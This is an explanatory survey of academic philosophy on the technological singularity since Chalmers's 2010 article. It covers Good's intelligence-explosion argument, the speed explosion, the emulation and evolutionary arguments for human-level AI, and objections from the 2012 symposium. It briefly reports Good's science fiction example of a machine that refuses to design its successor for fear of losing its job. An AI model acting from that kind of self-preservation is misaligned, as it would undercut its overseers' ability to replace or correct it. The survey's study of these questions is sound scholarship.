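# Academic philosophy and the singularity since 2010

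## What "singularity" meant before philosophers took it up

The technological singularity is a hypothetical event in which machines become more intelligent than people and design still more intelligent machines, which do the same, until intelligence has risen far beyond the human level. The statistician I. J. Good published the basic reasoning in 1965. For most of the next 45 years, the idea was a subject for science fiction writers, futurists and online forums. In 2010 David Chalmers, a philosopher known mainly for work on consciousness, set out the reasoning premise by premise in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, and philosophers, AI researchers and others replied in print. Their debate bears on whether the argument is good, and on whether academic attention made a futurist idea more respectable or separated the argument from the futurists who had promoted it.

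### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The rest of the argument is short:

1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
3. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it can therefore design a machine better than itself.
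4. The same reasoning applies to the machine it designs, and to the one after that.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He did not spell out step 3. Chalmers (2010) does so in *The Singularity*, and adds that the sequence follows only if each machine does what it is capable of. The four steps also don't specify how large each improvement is, so Chalmers adds a "proportionality thesis" linking gains in intelligence to gains in design ability.

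The argument takes up one paragraph of Good's monograph, which is mostly about how a brain, or a large artificial neural network, might store memories and meanings. A few nearby remarks anticipate later disputes. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with human intelligence, since people can already make human brains by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost. He gave no reason for the factor of two. He also recalled a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor for fear of losing its job, and answered that the machine could still improve itself bit by bit by acquiring new equipment.

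Good thought that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the twentieth century, and he called it the last invention that people need ever make. That phrase became famous, usually without his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers quotes the passage but stops just before those words. Good estimated the machine's value at a million times that of the economist John Maynard Keynes, but he was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative.

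### How the word spread

Good did not use the word "singularity". The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had used it in 1958, recalling a conversation in which John von Neumann spoke of accelerating technology and an approaching "essential singularity" in human history. But von Neumann seems to have meant ordinary progress at a very rapid pace. The science fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge attached the word to superhuman intelligence. According to quotations in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and put the idea into print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He wrote there that once people create minds greater than their own, the world will pass beyond their understanding, and he compared this to the center of a black hole. He complained that this made realistic stories about the far future impossible to write.

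A decade later Vinge took the idea to a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good's paragraph, including the condition that the machine be docile, and thought Good had seen the runaway growth in intelligence but not its most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

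The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word to a much larger public with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He reasoned from long-run trends in technology, an approach later authors call the argument from acceleration, and expected human-level AI by 2030. A reference entry on the internet forum LessWrong gives 2045 as his date for the singularity itself.

### Three senses and three schools

By then the word had several senses. Chalmers separates three. In the loose sense, a singularity is any period in which ever-faster technological change has unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it is a point at which speed and intelligence become infinite. What Chalmers calls the core sense falls between these. It is an intelligence explosion by Good's mechanism, in which machines design better machines, with no claim that anything becomes infinite. Chalmers uses the word only in this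 sense, as do the following chapters.

In a 2007 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the people who used the word "singularity" into three schools and gave each a modest core claim and a bolder strong claim. He wrote the post for his employer, the Singularity Institute, an independent organization that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
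|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect | Change follows smooth curves, which let forecasters date the arrival of AI fairly precisely | Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than humans will make a future different in kind from anything before | Nobody can predict what a smarter mind will do, so that future is absolutely unpredictable | Vinge |
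| Intelligence explosion | Smarter minds are better at making minds smarter still, which closes a feedback loop | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, up to the limits of physics | Good, Yudkowsky |

The core claims support one another, but Yudkowsky pointed out that the strong claims conflict. Suppose a forecaster extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. The forecast contradicts the strong event-horizon claim, which rules out forecasts of that period. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, because progress should speed up once the designers are no longer human. Much popular writing mixed the three together, and Yudkowsky called the result "Singularity paste".

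Chalmers's core sense of "singularity" thus takes its name from Vinge and its content from Good. Showing that Kurzweil's curves are unreliable therefore damages the accelerating-change school but does not affect Good's four steps.

### The speed explosion

Good's intelligence explosion, in which the designers get smarter, is often discussed alongside what Chalmers calls the speed explosion, in which they get faster. Machines as capable as human engineers design faster processors, then run on those processors and so finish the next design sooner.

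Chalmers credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, wrote *c* for the size of the computer science community, counting artificial members, and *x* for the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. Two equations link them:

*dc/dt = R·x*

*d(ln x)/dt = A·c*

In words, the community grows at the rate at which money (*R*) buys computing power, and the proportional improvement in computing power per dollar depends on how many researchers are working on it. Solomonoff set *A* so that the original human community would double *x* every four years. Combining the equations gives

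*dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R*

The squared term produces the singularity, because a quantity that grows in proportion to its own square reaches infinity at a definite time. If it grew only in proportion to itself, it would get large but stay finite at every date. With a yearly budget that would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at starting prices, the singularity comes after about 11 years. Cutting the budget to a tenth of that delays it only to about 21 years.

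Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He remarked that infinities in science usually mean the equations are no longer valid, and he assumed hundredfold growth in those 11 years instead. His model has runaway growth in the number of artificial researchers as well as in the power of their machines, and Chalmers gives the growth in number a separate name, the "population explosion".

Yudkowsky offered a simpler version in 1996. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work, as the workers experience time. Once the workers are machines, the first doubling takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year by the calendar, the third six months, and so on:

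2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The sum is finite because each term is half the one before. If the total is *S*, the terms after the first add up to *S*/2, so *S* = 2 + *S*/2 and *S* = 4. An unlimited number of doublings therefore fits into four years.

Chalmers combines the two explosions by supposing that each new generation is also 10% more intelligent than the last. On those assumptions the arithmetic runs as follows:

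| Generations completed | Time left until the four-year mark | Speed (start = 1) | Intelligence (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 years | 2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1 year | 4 | 1.21 |
| 10 | about 34 hours | about 1,000 | 2.6 |
| 20 | about 2 minutes | about 1 million | 6.7 |
| 30 | about a tenth of a second | about 1 billion | 17 |

The lower rows show why the series cannot run to its end in practice. After twenty generations, the machines have one minute to design, manufacture and switch on their successors. Chalmers argues that the doubling cannot go on forever if relativity and quantum mechanics are right, or even if energy is merely finite in a classical universe. Signals cannot travel faster than light, and a finite supply of energy can drive only so many operations a second. But the limit need not be low. Chalmers thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near what physics allows,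 which would leave machines a great deal of room to improve.

Neither a speed explosion nor an intelligence explosion implies the other. Vinge's example of speed without intelligence is a dog's mind run very fast, which may produce no human insight even after a thousand years of dog life. He called a human-level mind running at a faster speed "weak superhumanity" and reserved "strong superhumanity" for a mind of better quality. Intelligence could also grow without speed. If each generation were 10% smarter than the last but still needed two calendar years to build the next, ten generations would take twenty years, and nothing would become infinite at any date. Good's argument predicts a sequence of smarter machines but does not by itself provide a timetable.

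### What academics had said by 2010

Chalmers began the 2010 article by complaining that philosophers, cognitive scientists and AI researchers had mostly ignored the singularity, which ought to have fascinated them. Good was an eminent academic, but few readers took up his argument at the time, and later discussion went on in internet forums, popular books and workshops organized by the Singularity Institute. Chalmers guessed that the idea's speculative flavor had put academics off. His account is a well-placed observer's impression rather than a survey of journals. Awret (2012), in *Introduction*, agreed that the subject had until recently been less popular with philosophers than with novelists, mathematicians and futurists, but Awret was introducing a symposium on Chalmers's article and relied on Chalmers's account.

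Chalmers lists the few exceptions in a footnote: the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988 and 1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998 and 2003), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (2005) and the economist Robin Hanson (2008). Hofstadter had also organized symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000, and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had run some related events.

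Bostrom published *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously* (2003) in *Futures*, a journal for people who study the future professionally. He argued that machines have a substantial probability of outsmarting humans within 50 years, that the consequences would be immense, and that the prospect therefore deserves serious attention. He then answered five commentators.

Ellen Jenkins doubted the 50-year timeline, partly because human experience is so much richer than anything a camera and a robotic limb provide. Bostrom replied that people with severe sensory or motor deficits can still develop normal cognitive faculties. Steve Fuller accepted that such machines could be built but doubted that they would matter much unless ordinary middle-class people around the world had access to them. Bostrom answered that programs are cheap to copy, and that even a few such machines might produce inventions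 that change many fields. Jerry Ravetz argued that software grows so bloated and faulty that it cancels the gains from faster hardware. Bostrom thought this objection applied at most to hand-programmed AI, since a system modeled on the brain could tolerate errors as brains do. Graham Molitor accepted Bostrom's main contentions. Rakesh Kapoor did not dispute them either, but objected that the whole development was undesirable.

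The objections that Bostrom answered were reasonable to argue about, but none concerned the central step in Good's argument, from one machine that surpasses people to a series of machines that each surpass the last.

### Chalmers's terms

To examine that step, Chalmers named the stages. He uses "AI" to mean artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, a much higher bar than in everyday use. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. For simplicity, Chalmers initially assumes that intelligence can be compared across very different systems, as this scale requires, and he returns to the assumption later.

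Chalmers also set aside what he called "defeaters", meaning anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Some defeaters are situational, such as a nuclear war or a lack of resources. Others are motivational, because people or their machines might decide to stop. In Good's science fiction story, the machine's refusal to design its own replacement is a motivational defeater.

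Chalmers does not count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater. If he did, "there will be superintelligence, absent defeaters" would mean only that it will happen unless it doesn't. A defeater blocks the use of a capacity that exists, so a discovery that no intelligent system can design one better than itself would refute the argument rather than count as a defeater. Chalmers concedes that the distinction is unclear in some cases, and that resource limits could fall on either side of it.

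### From a talk to two collections

Chalmers had come across these ideas long before writing about them. In Chalmers's 2012 response, *The Singularity: A Reply*, he recalls thinking about an intelligence explosion as a graduate student in Hofstadter's laboratory in the early 1990s and finding the word "singularity" on Yudkowsky's website in 1997. An invitation from outside the universities prompted him to work the ideas up, and publication followed quickly:

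- 2009: Chalmers speaks at the Singularity Summit, the Singularity Institute's conference, in New York.
- 2010: Chalmers gives talks on the argument at several universities and at a consciousness conference in Tucson, where he and Uziel Awret agree at a party to plan a special journal issue. The article, "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis", appears in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*.
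- 2012: The same journal publishes 26 commentaries across two special issues, along with Chalmers's reply. Nine of the commentators are academic philosophers and eight are AI researchers.
- 2012: Springer publishes a separate collection, *Singularity Hypotheses: A Scientific and Philosophical Assessment*. Its editors are Amnon Eden, James Moor, Johnny Søraker and Eric Steinhart, the last of whom also wrote for the symposium.

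## Will machines match human intelligence and then exceed it?

Good explained why one ultraintelligent machine would lead to others, but he gave little reason to expect the first one. Chalmers fills the gap by dividing the route to superintelligence into three premises, each with a time limit:

1. There will be AI before long, absent defeaters.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
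3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He adds up the three limits to define "before too long", which again comes to "within centuries", give or take an extra century. These limits are generous by the standards of the singularity's advocates. In 1996 Yudkowsky used hardware trends to predict a singularity by 2021, though he later gave up both the date and the reasoning. Because Chalmers allows centuries, he can concede that AI is a long way off and still defend the first premise.

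Chalmers calls premise 1 the equivalence premise, premise 2 the extension premise and premise 3 the amplification premise. Good's reasoning supports only the amplification premise, so the other two need separate arguments. Because the premises are numbered, anyone who rejects the conclusion also has to pick one to deny. But of the seven wholehearted skeptics Chalmers counted among the 26 commentaries, only three, Selmer Bringsjord, Drew McDermott and Arkady Plotnitsky, addressed his arguments in detail.

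### Why Chalmers measures intelligence by behavior

John Searle and Ned Block had argued decades earlier that a machine could behave intelligently without having a mind. Searle imagined a person who gives fluent answers in Chinese by following written rules for manipulating symbols, without understanding the language. Block imagined a machine that looks up each reply in an enormous table. On their view, even a perfect emulation of a brain might not think.

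Chalmers believes that Searle and Block are both wrong, but his argument doesn't depend on it. He stipulates that intelligence, for the purposes of the argument, depends entirely on how a system behaves and would behave, where behavior means physical output. A machine that produces superintelligent inventions or weapons designs will transform the world whether or not it is conscious. Searle and Block could therefore accept all four lines of the argument and still hold that the machines have no minds. The stipulation only postpones the question of consciousness, which matters a great deal for proposals to move a human mind into a computer.

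The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any scale of intelligence people devise will be so centered on human beings that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers answered that such a scale would at least track something people care about, so an intelligence explosion measured on it would still be enormously significant.

### The emulation argument

Chalmers's main argument for premise 1 concerns brain emulation, a simulation of the brain's internal processes in enough detail to reproduce its approximate patterns of behavior. It goes as follows:

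1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Chalmers supports step 1 by arguing that every organ of the body appears to be a system of parts that obey physical laws, and he sees no reason why the brain would be an exception. He supports step 2 by arguing that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, and that a close enough simulation of a machine's microphysics emulates the machine. He adds that scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological systems. Step 3 follows from the behavioral definition, since an emulation that behaves roughly as a brain does is roughly as intelligent.

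Among earlier critics of AI, J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal proof, that people are more sophisticated than any machine. Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus argued that no computing machine could emulate human thought. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a conventional computer, or a computer at all. Penrose thinks that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he still regards it as a mechanical system, so engineers might build a device that relies on the same processes. Dreyfus objected to the idea that the brain follows symbolic rules, and his objection need not apply to machines that work differently, such as artificial neural networks.

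This saves the conclusion but weakens the support for step 2. If Penrose is right, an ordinary computer cannot simulate the relevant physics, and Chalmers's argument depends on engineers learning to exploit physics that nobody yet understands.

The reply also doesn't answer a Cartesian dualist, who holds that a nonphysical mind steers the brain. Chalmers is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence for this one. Even if consciousness helps cause behavior, he sees little reason to think its role can't be emulated. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

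### Understanding, embodiment and culture

Three of the skeptics in the symposium each named something they feared an artificial mind would lack. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield wrote her commentary on Chalmers to provide "reality checks" on the philosophy. Awret, who edited the symposium, reports that Greenfield considers the brain non-computational. She accepted that one could imagine replacing neurons with artificial parts, but called the scenario meaningless in reality. She also thought consciousness was crucial for values, understanding and wisdom.

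Chalmers thought the missing ingredient was understanding, and pointed out that his argument still works with "understanding" in place of "intelligence". Brains and evolution produced human understanding, so brain emulation or artificial evolution should produce it too, and systems that understand more should be able to create systems that understand more still.

The substitution is fair if understanding shows up in what a system can do, such as explaining a result or inventing a device. But Greenfield tied understanding to consciousness. If she is right, a system could pass every behavioral test and still lack understanding. To answer her, Chalmers would need his further view that copying a brain's internal organization also copies its consciousness. He holds that view, but premise 1 was not supposed to depend on it. Greenfield's objection therefore counts against the claim that machines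 will understand, but much less against the claim that they will match people's output.

Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics, thought that machines lacked a body situated in a world. In Awret's summary, Heylighen denied that the brain simply processes symbols and regarded it as inseparable from its immediate environment. He also doubted that anyone could successfully simulate senses that evolution has refined over hundreds of millions of years. The psychiatrist Chris Nunn stressed culture, and argued that information depends so heavily on context that intelligence is hard even to define.

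Chalmers answers both Heylighen and Nunn by saying that engineers can give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or emulate a brain together with its physical and cultural surroundings. He concedes that the second option may take more resources than emulating a brain alone. Heylighen also suggests that a lack of values could slow an intelligence explosion until it levels off, because values need a rich environment to develop. Chalmers replies that an AI in a rich environment would not have this problem. His answers to Heylighen and Nunn are better than his answer to Greenfield, because engineers can supply a body and social surroundings without first settling what consciousness is.

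### Self-knowledge and complexity

Igor Aleksander, an AI researcher, gave two reasons for doubt. He argued that existing AI was nowhere near the human level, and that designing a system that surpasses people would require complete self-knowledge, including a complete cognitive psychology. The first point counts against forecasts of a few years, and perhaps of a few decades, but Chalmers had allowed centuries. Chalmers replied to the second that engineers could emulate a brain by brute force and learn how it works afterward by experimenting on the emulation. Artificial evolution and machine learning might also reach intelligence by a path very different from the human one.

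Later events support Chalmers on self-knowledge. The engineers who build large neural networks choose a design and a training procedure, and the network learns its abilities from data. These engineers have no complete theory of human psychology, and they only partly understand what happens inside their networks.

Plotnitsky, a cultural theorist, did attack the emulation argument head-on. He denied that computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, according to Awret, and thought that the brain might be too complex to emulate in the time allowed. Chalmers can give up the claim about arbitrary closeness without much loss, since an emulation only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behavior. The complexity of the brain is a harder problem, and here Chalmers offered a rough schedule:

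- By the end of this century, scientists can simulate individual brain cells, their connections and the way those connections change.
- Another century is enough for any remaining internal structure in neurons and for the brain's overall architecture.
- A third century takes care of the body and its interactions with the environment.

Chalmers called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" and meant them to be conservative. A report by Anders Sandberg and Bostrom had suggested that emulation might be possible within decades, but Chalmers doubted this. On his own schedule, emulation could take until about 2300, which is compatible with premise 1. But he also thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100. Reaching it by then would require either faster progress than his schedule allows for or a route other than emulation.

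### The evolutionary argument

The second argument for premise 1 begins with evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without foresight or any intelligence to begin with. Chalmers infers that people, who can plan, should be able to produce AI much faster. To block some objections, he adds that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously", meaning without divine help or extraordinary luck.

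In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examined this argument far more closely than Chalmers had and divided it into two versions. In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution's success shows that the problem of intelligence isn't very hard, so engineers will probably solve it somehow. In the argument from evolutionary algorithms, engineers run artificial evolution on fast computers and get similar results.

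The first version of the evolutionary argument depends on optimism about engineers, which facts about evolution cannot justify. Someone confident enough that engineers can find clever tricks would expect them to succeed even at problems evolution could hardly solve, and so would not need the argument.

The second version depends on computing power, which Shulman and Bostrom tried to estimate. They assumed that evolving an intelligent program means testing many candidate brains, so they counted neurons. They chose insect neurons because insects are so numerous.

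| Quantity | Rough estimate |
|---|---|
| Insects alive at one time | 10¹⁹ |
| Neurons in each, using the fruit fly's figure | 10⁵ |
| Insect neurons in total | 10²⁴ |
| Neurons in total, with other animals added | 10²⁵ |
| Operations per second to simulate one neuron | from about 1 to about 10¹⁰, depending on detail |
| Speed-up needed to run a billion years of evolution in one year | 10⁹ |

Multiplying the last three rows gives between 10³⁴ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second. Shulman and Bostrom state the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, so their lower figure is a thousand times smaller than their inputs imply. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote ran at 10¹⁶. Ordinary computers were then becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years, and a century at that rate would add about fifteen zeros, giving 10³¹.

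Engineers could avoid much of this work. A great deal of it had nothing to do with intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution kept producing mutations that are always lethal. Sometimes it selected against intelligence, because a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature. Shulman and Bostrom thought engineers might reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10⁵, 10¹⁰ or 10²⁵, and saw no good way to choose among these figures. A skeptic could raise the requirement again by insisting on a realistic simulated world for the creatures. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the argument from evolutionary algorithms probably fails.

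### Would anyone notice if intelligence were rare?

Both versions also assume that human intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, and the fact that it evolved on Earth is poor evidence for this. Even if intelligence appeared on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ of the planets that have life, every civilization would still find that evolution had produced its ancestors, because the other planets would have no observers. This is an observation selection effect, and Shulman and Bostrom's paper is largely about whether the evolutionary argument still holds given this effect.

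The answer depends on an unsettled question about how people should reason from their own existence. In Shulman and Bostrom's illustration, God tosses a fair coin, then creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. A woman who knows this learns that she is in one of the first ten rooms. How confident should she be that the coin landed heads?

Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, she should reason as if she were picked at random from all the people who exist. She is certain to be in one of the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, and has a 1 in 100 chance of being in one if it landed tails. So heads is a hundred times as likely as tails, with a probability of 100/101. The Self-Indication Assumption adds that a person's existence is evidence that many people exist. Before she learned her room number, she should therefore have thought tails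 a hundred times as likely as heads, because tails produces a hundred times as many people. Learning the number raises the odds of heads by the same factor, which leaves the odds even.

Under self-sampling alone, the bare fact that humans evolved is no evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, because all evolved observers see that they evolved, whether intelligence is common or rare. Adding self-indication overwhelmingly favors easy evolution, which predicts vastly more observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all other evidence favored hard evolution by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in self-indication should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that hard evolution is false. They acknowledge that many readers will distrust a principle that yields such strong conclusions from so little observation. Self-indication also requires anyone who assigns some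 probability to there being infinitely many observers like us to become certain that there are.

Readers who reject the self-indication assumption need evidence that selection effects do not distort. Observers must find that intelligence evolved in their own ancestry, but they need not find anything like it in other lineages. Octopuses use tools, remember and communicate visually, yet their last common ancestor with humans was a tiny worm that lived at least 560 million years ago. Crows and elephants also developed their abilities separately. So evolving fairly clever animals from primitive nervous systems probably did not require extraordinary luck.

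Some gaps remain. Nervous systems evolved only once, so they might have been a fluke that octopuses and people share. Octopus brains may also work in a way that doesn't scale up, much as a chess program doesn't scale up to general reasoning. No other species on Earth has reached the human level, although Shulman and Bostrom note that people may have prevented this by driving their nearest rivals extinct and taking over the niche.

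A second line of evidence comes from timing. Brandon Carter and Robin Hanson had each modeled evolution as a series of "hard steps", each of which would normally take longer than the whole period in which a planet can support life. In a simple form of this model, the chance of completing *n* hard steps within a time *t* is proportional to *tⁿ*. Humans appeared about four-fifths of the way through Earth's habitable period. If there were seven hard steps, the share of successful planets that get there so early is

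0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

or about one in five. If there were a hundred, it would be about one in five billion. Earth's history therefore fits a handful of hard steps much better than hundreds. The model also makes it very likely that at most one of them falls in the six million years since humans and chimpanzees parted ways.

This evidence limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty, so even on the most favorable reading, one step could have been arbitrarily improbable. The likely position of such a step in evolutionary history helps the case for AI. If it was the origin of life or of complex cells, engineers can ignore it, because they have electricity and computer chips and do not need to reinvent metabolism. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that selection effects weaken the evolutionary argument but do not defeat it.

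Chalmers agreed with most of this. He was fairly sympathetic to self-indication and accepted the evidence from octopuses. But because of selection effects and the complexity of evolution's history, which Plotnitsky had also raised, he now thought it best to rest premise 1 mainly on emulation and give the evolutionary argument a secondary role. He pointed out that the premise needs only one sound argument to support it.

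### From AI to AI+

The retreat to emulation makes the next premise harder to defend. Computer products usually become obsolete soon after they appear, because something better replaces them, and Chalmers expects the same of AI. He puts this in terms of an "extendible method", one that people can easily improve to yield more intelligent systems:

1. If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
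2. If an extendible method produces AI, people will have the capacity to extend the method soon after.
3. Extending the method will yield AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition, so the argument depends on step 1. The standard way to create a human-level intelligence today is to have a child, and nobody knows how to improve that method so that it reliably produces geniuses. Emulation has a similar weakness, because improving an emulation of an ordinary brain makes it a more accurate copy, and beyond a certain point greater accuracy doesn't make it more intelligent.

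Other methods look more promising. Programmers can improve almost any program they write, and if a learning algorithm or artificial evolution produced a human-level AI, researchers could refine the process and run it for longer. Chalmers doubted that direct programming would succeed, but he thought that learning or evolution should be able to produce AI if AI is possible at all.

In 2012 Chalmers rested premise 1 mainly on emulation, the method that supports premise 2 least. He had already suggested in 2010 that if emulation came first, it would help people find an extendible method. They could run the emulated brains on faster hardware or in large groups, modify them, and use them to find out how thinking works. That is plausible, but it is an extra prediction about research that doesn't follow from the definition of "extendible".

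Chalmers also considered enhancing the brain with drugs, surgery, genetic changes or implants. He measured human intelligence by present-day standards and counted brains with nonbiological parts as artificial, so a sufficiently intelligent person with an implant would be AI+. He expected such enhancement to be at best a first stage, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture probably also imposes limits.

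Someone could still deny premise 2 by claiming that people are already about as intelligent as anything can be, or that human designers can build minds only up to their own level. Chalmers found both ideas possible but not very plausible. In Chalmers and Dennett's *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, Chalmers estimates that about a hundred billion human minds have existed and calls them a tiny corner of the space of possible minds. It would be a strange coincidence if that corner held the best ones. Still, the size of the space shows only that it has room for better minds, and a designer would also need a way to build them.

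The blog post *The Singularity, Again* reports that Block raised a related doubt when he commented on one of Chalmers's talks. He suggested that human intelligence might be a disparate "bag of tricks" that won't explode. If so, researchers might have to improve the tricks one at a time, and improving one would not necessarily help with the others. This is a good reason to doubt that progress from AI to AI+ will be smooth, but a weaker reason to doubt that it will happen, because researchers can work on many tricks at once and some methods may improve several together.

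### McDermott on the limits of extension

McDermott, an AI researcher, objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that premise 2 requires only a modest extension, enough to get from AI to AI+, and that his argument for premise 3 doesn't rely on extendible methods, because he expects more intelligent systems to invent new methods. Chalmers is right about the structure of his argument, but "modest" understates a step that may start at the level of an average person and has to end above that of the most intelligent person.

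*Theorem (informal statement)* (McDermott 2012) gave the objection a mathematical form. According to its theorem, there are no extendible methods in Chalmers's sense unless P = NP. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check within the same kind of limit. A completed sudoku is easy to check, for example, but large sudokus seem very hard to solve. Nobody knows whether the two classes are the same.

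The theorem depends on a demanding reading of "extendible". McDermott requires each improved program to solve, in a reasonable time, every problem up to a certain size in one of the hardest families in NP, with the size growing at each step. Chalmers does not require this. People cannot solve all such problems quickly either, yet some are much more intelligent than others. A machine could surpass every human scientist by finding good approximate answers more often, without a fast method that works in all cases. So even if P and NP differ, this argument does not refute premise 2.

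McDermott made a less formal objection that does bear on the premise. As Awret summarizes it, breakthroughs in hardware design are discontinuous and unpredictable, so nobody can count on smooth improvement. That makes "soon after" less certain, but an unpredictable breakthrough can still arrive within decades, which is soon enough to meet the time limit. Chalmers notes that McDermott allows for AI+. They disagree instead about whether such systems could go on to AI++, since McDermott argued that each gain might be smaller than the last.

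### Bringsjord and machines beyond Turing's

Bringsjord, a philosopher, looked for a flaw in the theory of computation. A Turing machine is a simple mathematical model of a computer that can in principle compute anything an ordinary computer can. Mathematicians have also described hypothetical "super-Turing" machines that could compute more. One of these could determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever stop running, which Alan Turing proved no Turing machine can do.

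Bringsjord's main argument was that a Turing-level machine can never create a super-Turing one, so a series of machines that starts with ordinary AI can never reach AI++. He also argued that people are at the super-Turing level and AI is limited to the Turing level. If so, machines cannot even match people, and premise 1 is false.

Bringsjord's main argument works only if superintelligence requires super-Turing powers, and Chalmers saw no reason to think it does. If human minds are at the Turing level, so are those of mice, apes and Einstein, and that level contains enormous differences in intelligence. Bringsjord gave no reason to think that people are near the top of it. Chalmers added that the mathematical result covers only machines that work with their own internal resources and digital signals. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can compute, an AI that can observe and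 manipulate the physical world might build a super-Turing device from them.

Bringsjord gave no argument in the symposium for his claim that people are super-Turing. Elsewhere he had appealed to Gödel's theorem, but Chalmers thinks that such arguments fail. Even if Bringsjord is right, human brains are part of nature, so natural processes must provide the extra power, and engineers might use the same processes in a machine. Chalmers gave the same reply to Penrose, and it has the same weakness here, since it relies on physics that nobody has yet found. Chalmers doesn't need this reply to answer the main argument, because the range of minds within the Turing level is enough to answer it.

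### The two premises in late 2026

In 2010 Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within three decades, but he put the probability that it would arrive before 2100 at more than one-half. He noted that every approach to AI had proved harder than its pioneers expected, and he saw their failed predictions as a reason for caution even where they had been reasonable at the time. He thought the main bottleneck was software and that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms.

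Sixteen years later, machine learning has produced the most capable AI systems, and nobody has emulated a human brain. Chalmers had listed machine learning among the possible routes and rightly called it extendible. Researchers have repeatedly built more capable systems by enlarging their networks, training them longer and improving the algorithms. Several leaders of AI companies now expect human-level AI within a few years, well within the period in which its arrival would have surprised Chalmers.

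He was less right to play down hardware. Neural networks were an old idea by 2010. Researchers have since found much better designs for them, but a large part of the progress came from training them with far more computing power and data. Forecasters who extrapolated hardware trends often got the dates wrong, but they were right that hardware mattered.

The success of machine learning also removes the awkward fit between the two premises. Brain emulation is still a respectable argument that human-level AI is possible in principle, but it is no longer the main reason to expect it. People can extend machine learning, the leading method, so the step from AI to AI+ doesn't have to wait for emulated brains to help find an extendible method.

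Machines may not progress in the order Chalmers described, first matching an average person and some time later surpassing the best. Shulman and Bostrom wrote in 2012 that machines were unlikely to be at the human level in everything at once, because software was already superhuman in many fields. Current systems are similarly uneven. By the time such a system matches an average person at its weakest tasks, it will already be far ahead of the most capable people at many others, so little may then separate AI from AI+.

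## Will machines that exceed us build ever more intelligent successors?

According to the amplification premise, if engineers build a machine more intelligent than any person, machines as far above people in intelligence as people are above mice will follow within decades, unless defeaters prevent it. Chalmers rewrote Good's argument for this premise as a mathematical induction, which works like a row of dominoes. If the first one falls and each one knocks over the next, they all fall.

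### The induction

Chalmers calls the first AI+ "AI₁" and its creator, whether a person or a machine, "AI₀". The step δ (delta) is the difference in intelligence between the two. AI₂ is a machine that AI₁ creates and that exceeds AI₁ by at least δ. AI₃ is a machine that AI₂ creates and that exceeds AI₂ by at least δ, and so on. The argument goes as follows:

1. If there is AI+, there is an AI₁.
2. If any machine in the series exists, the next one will exist too, absent defeaters.
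3. If the series never ends, it will reach AI++.
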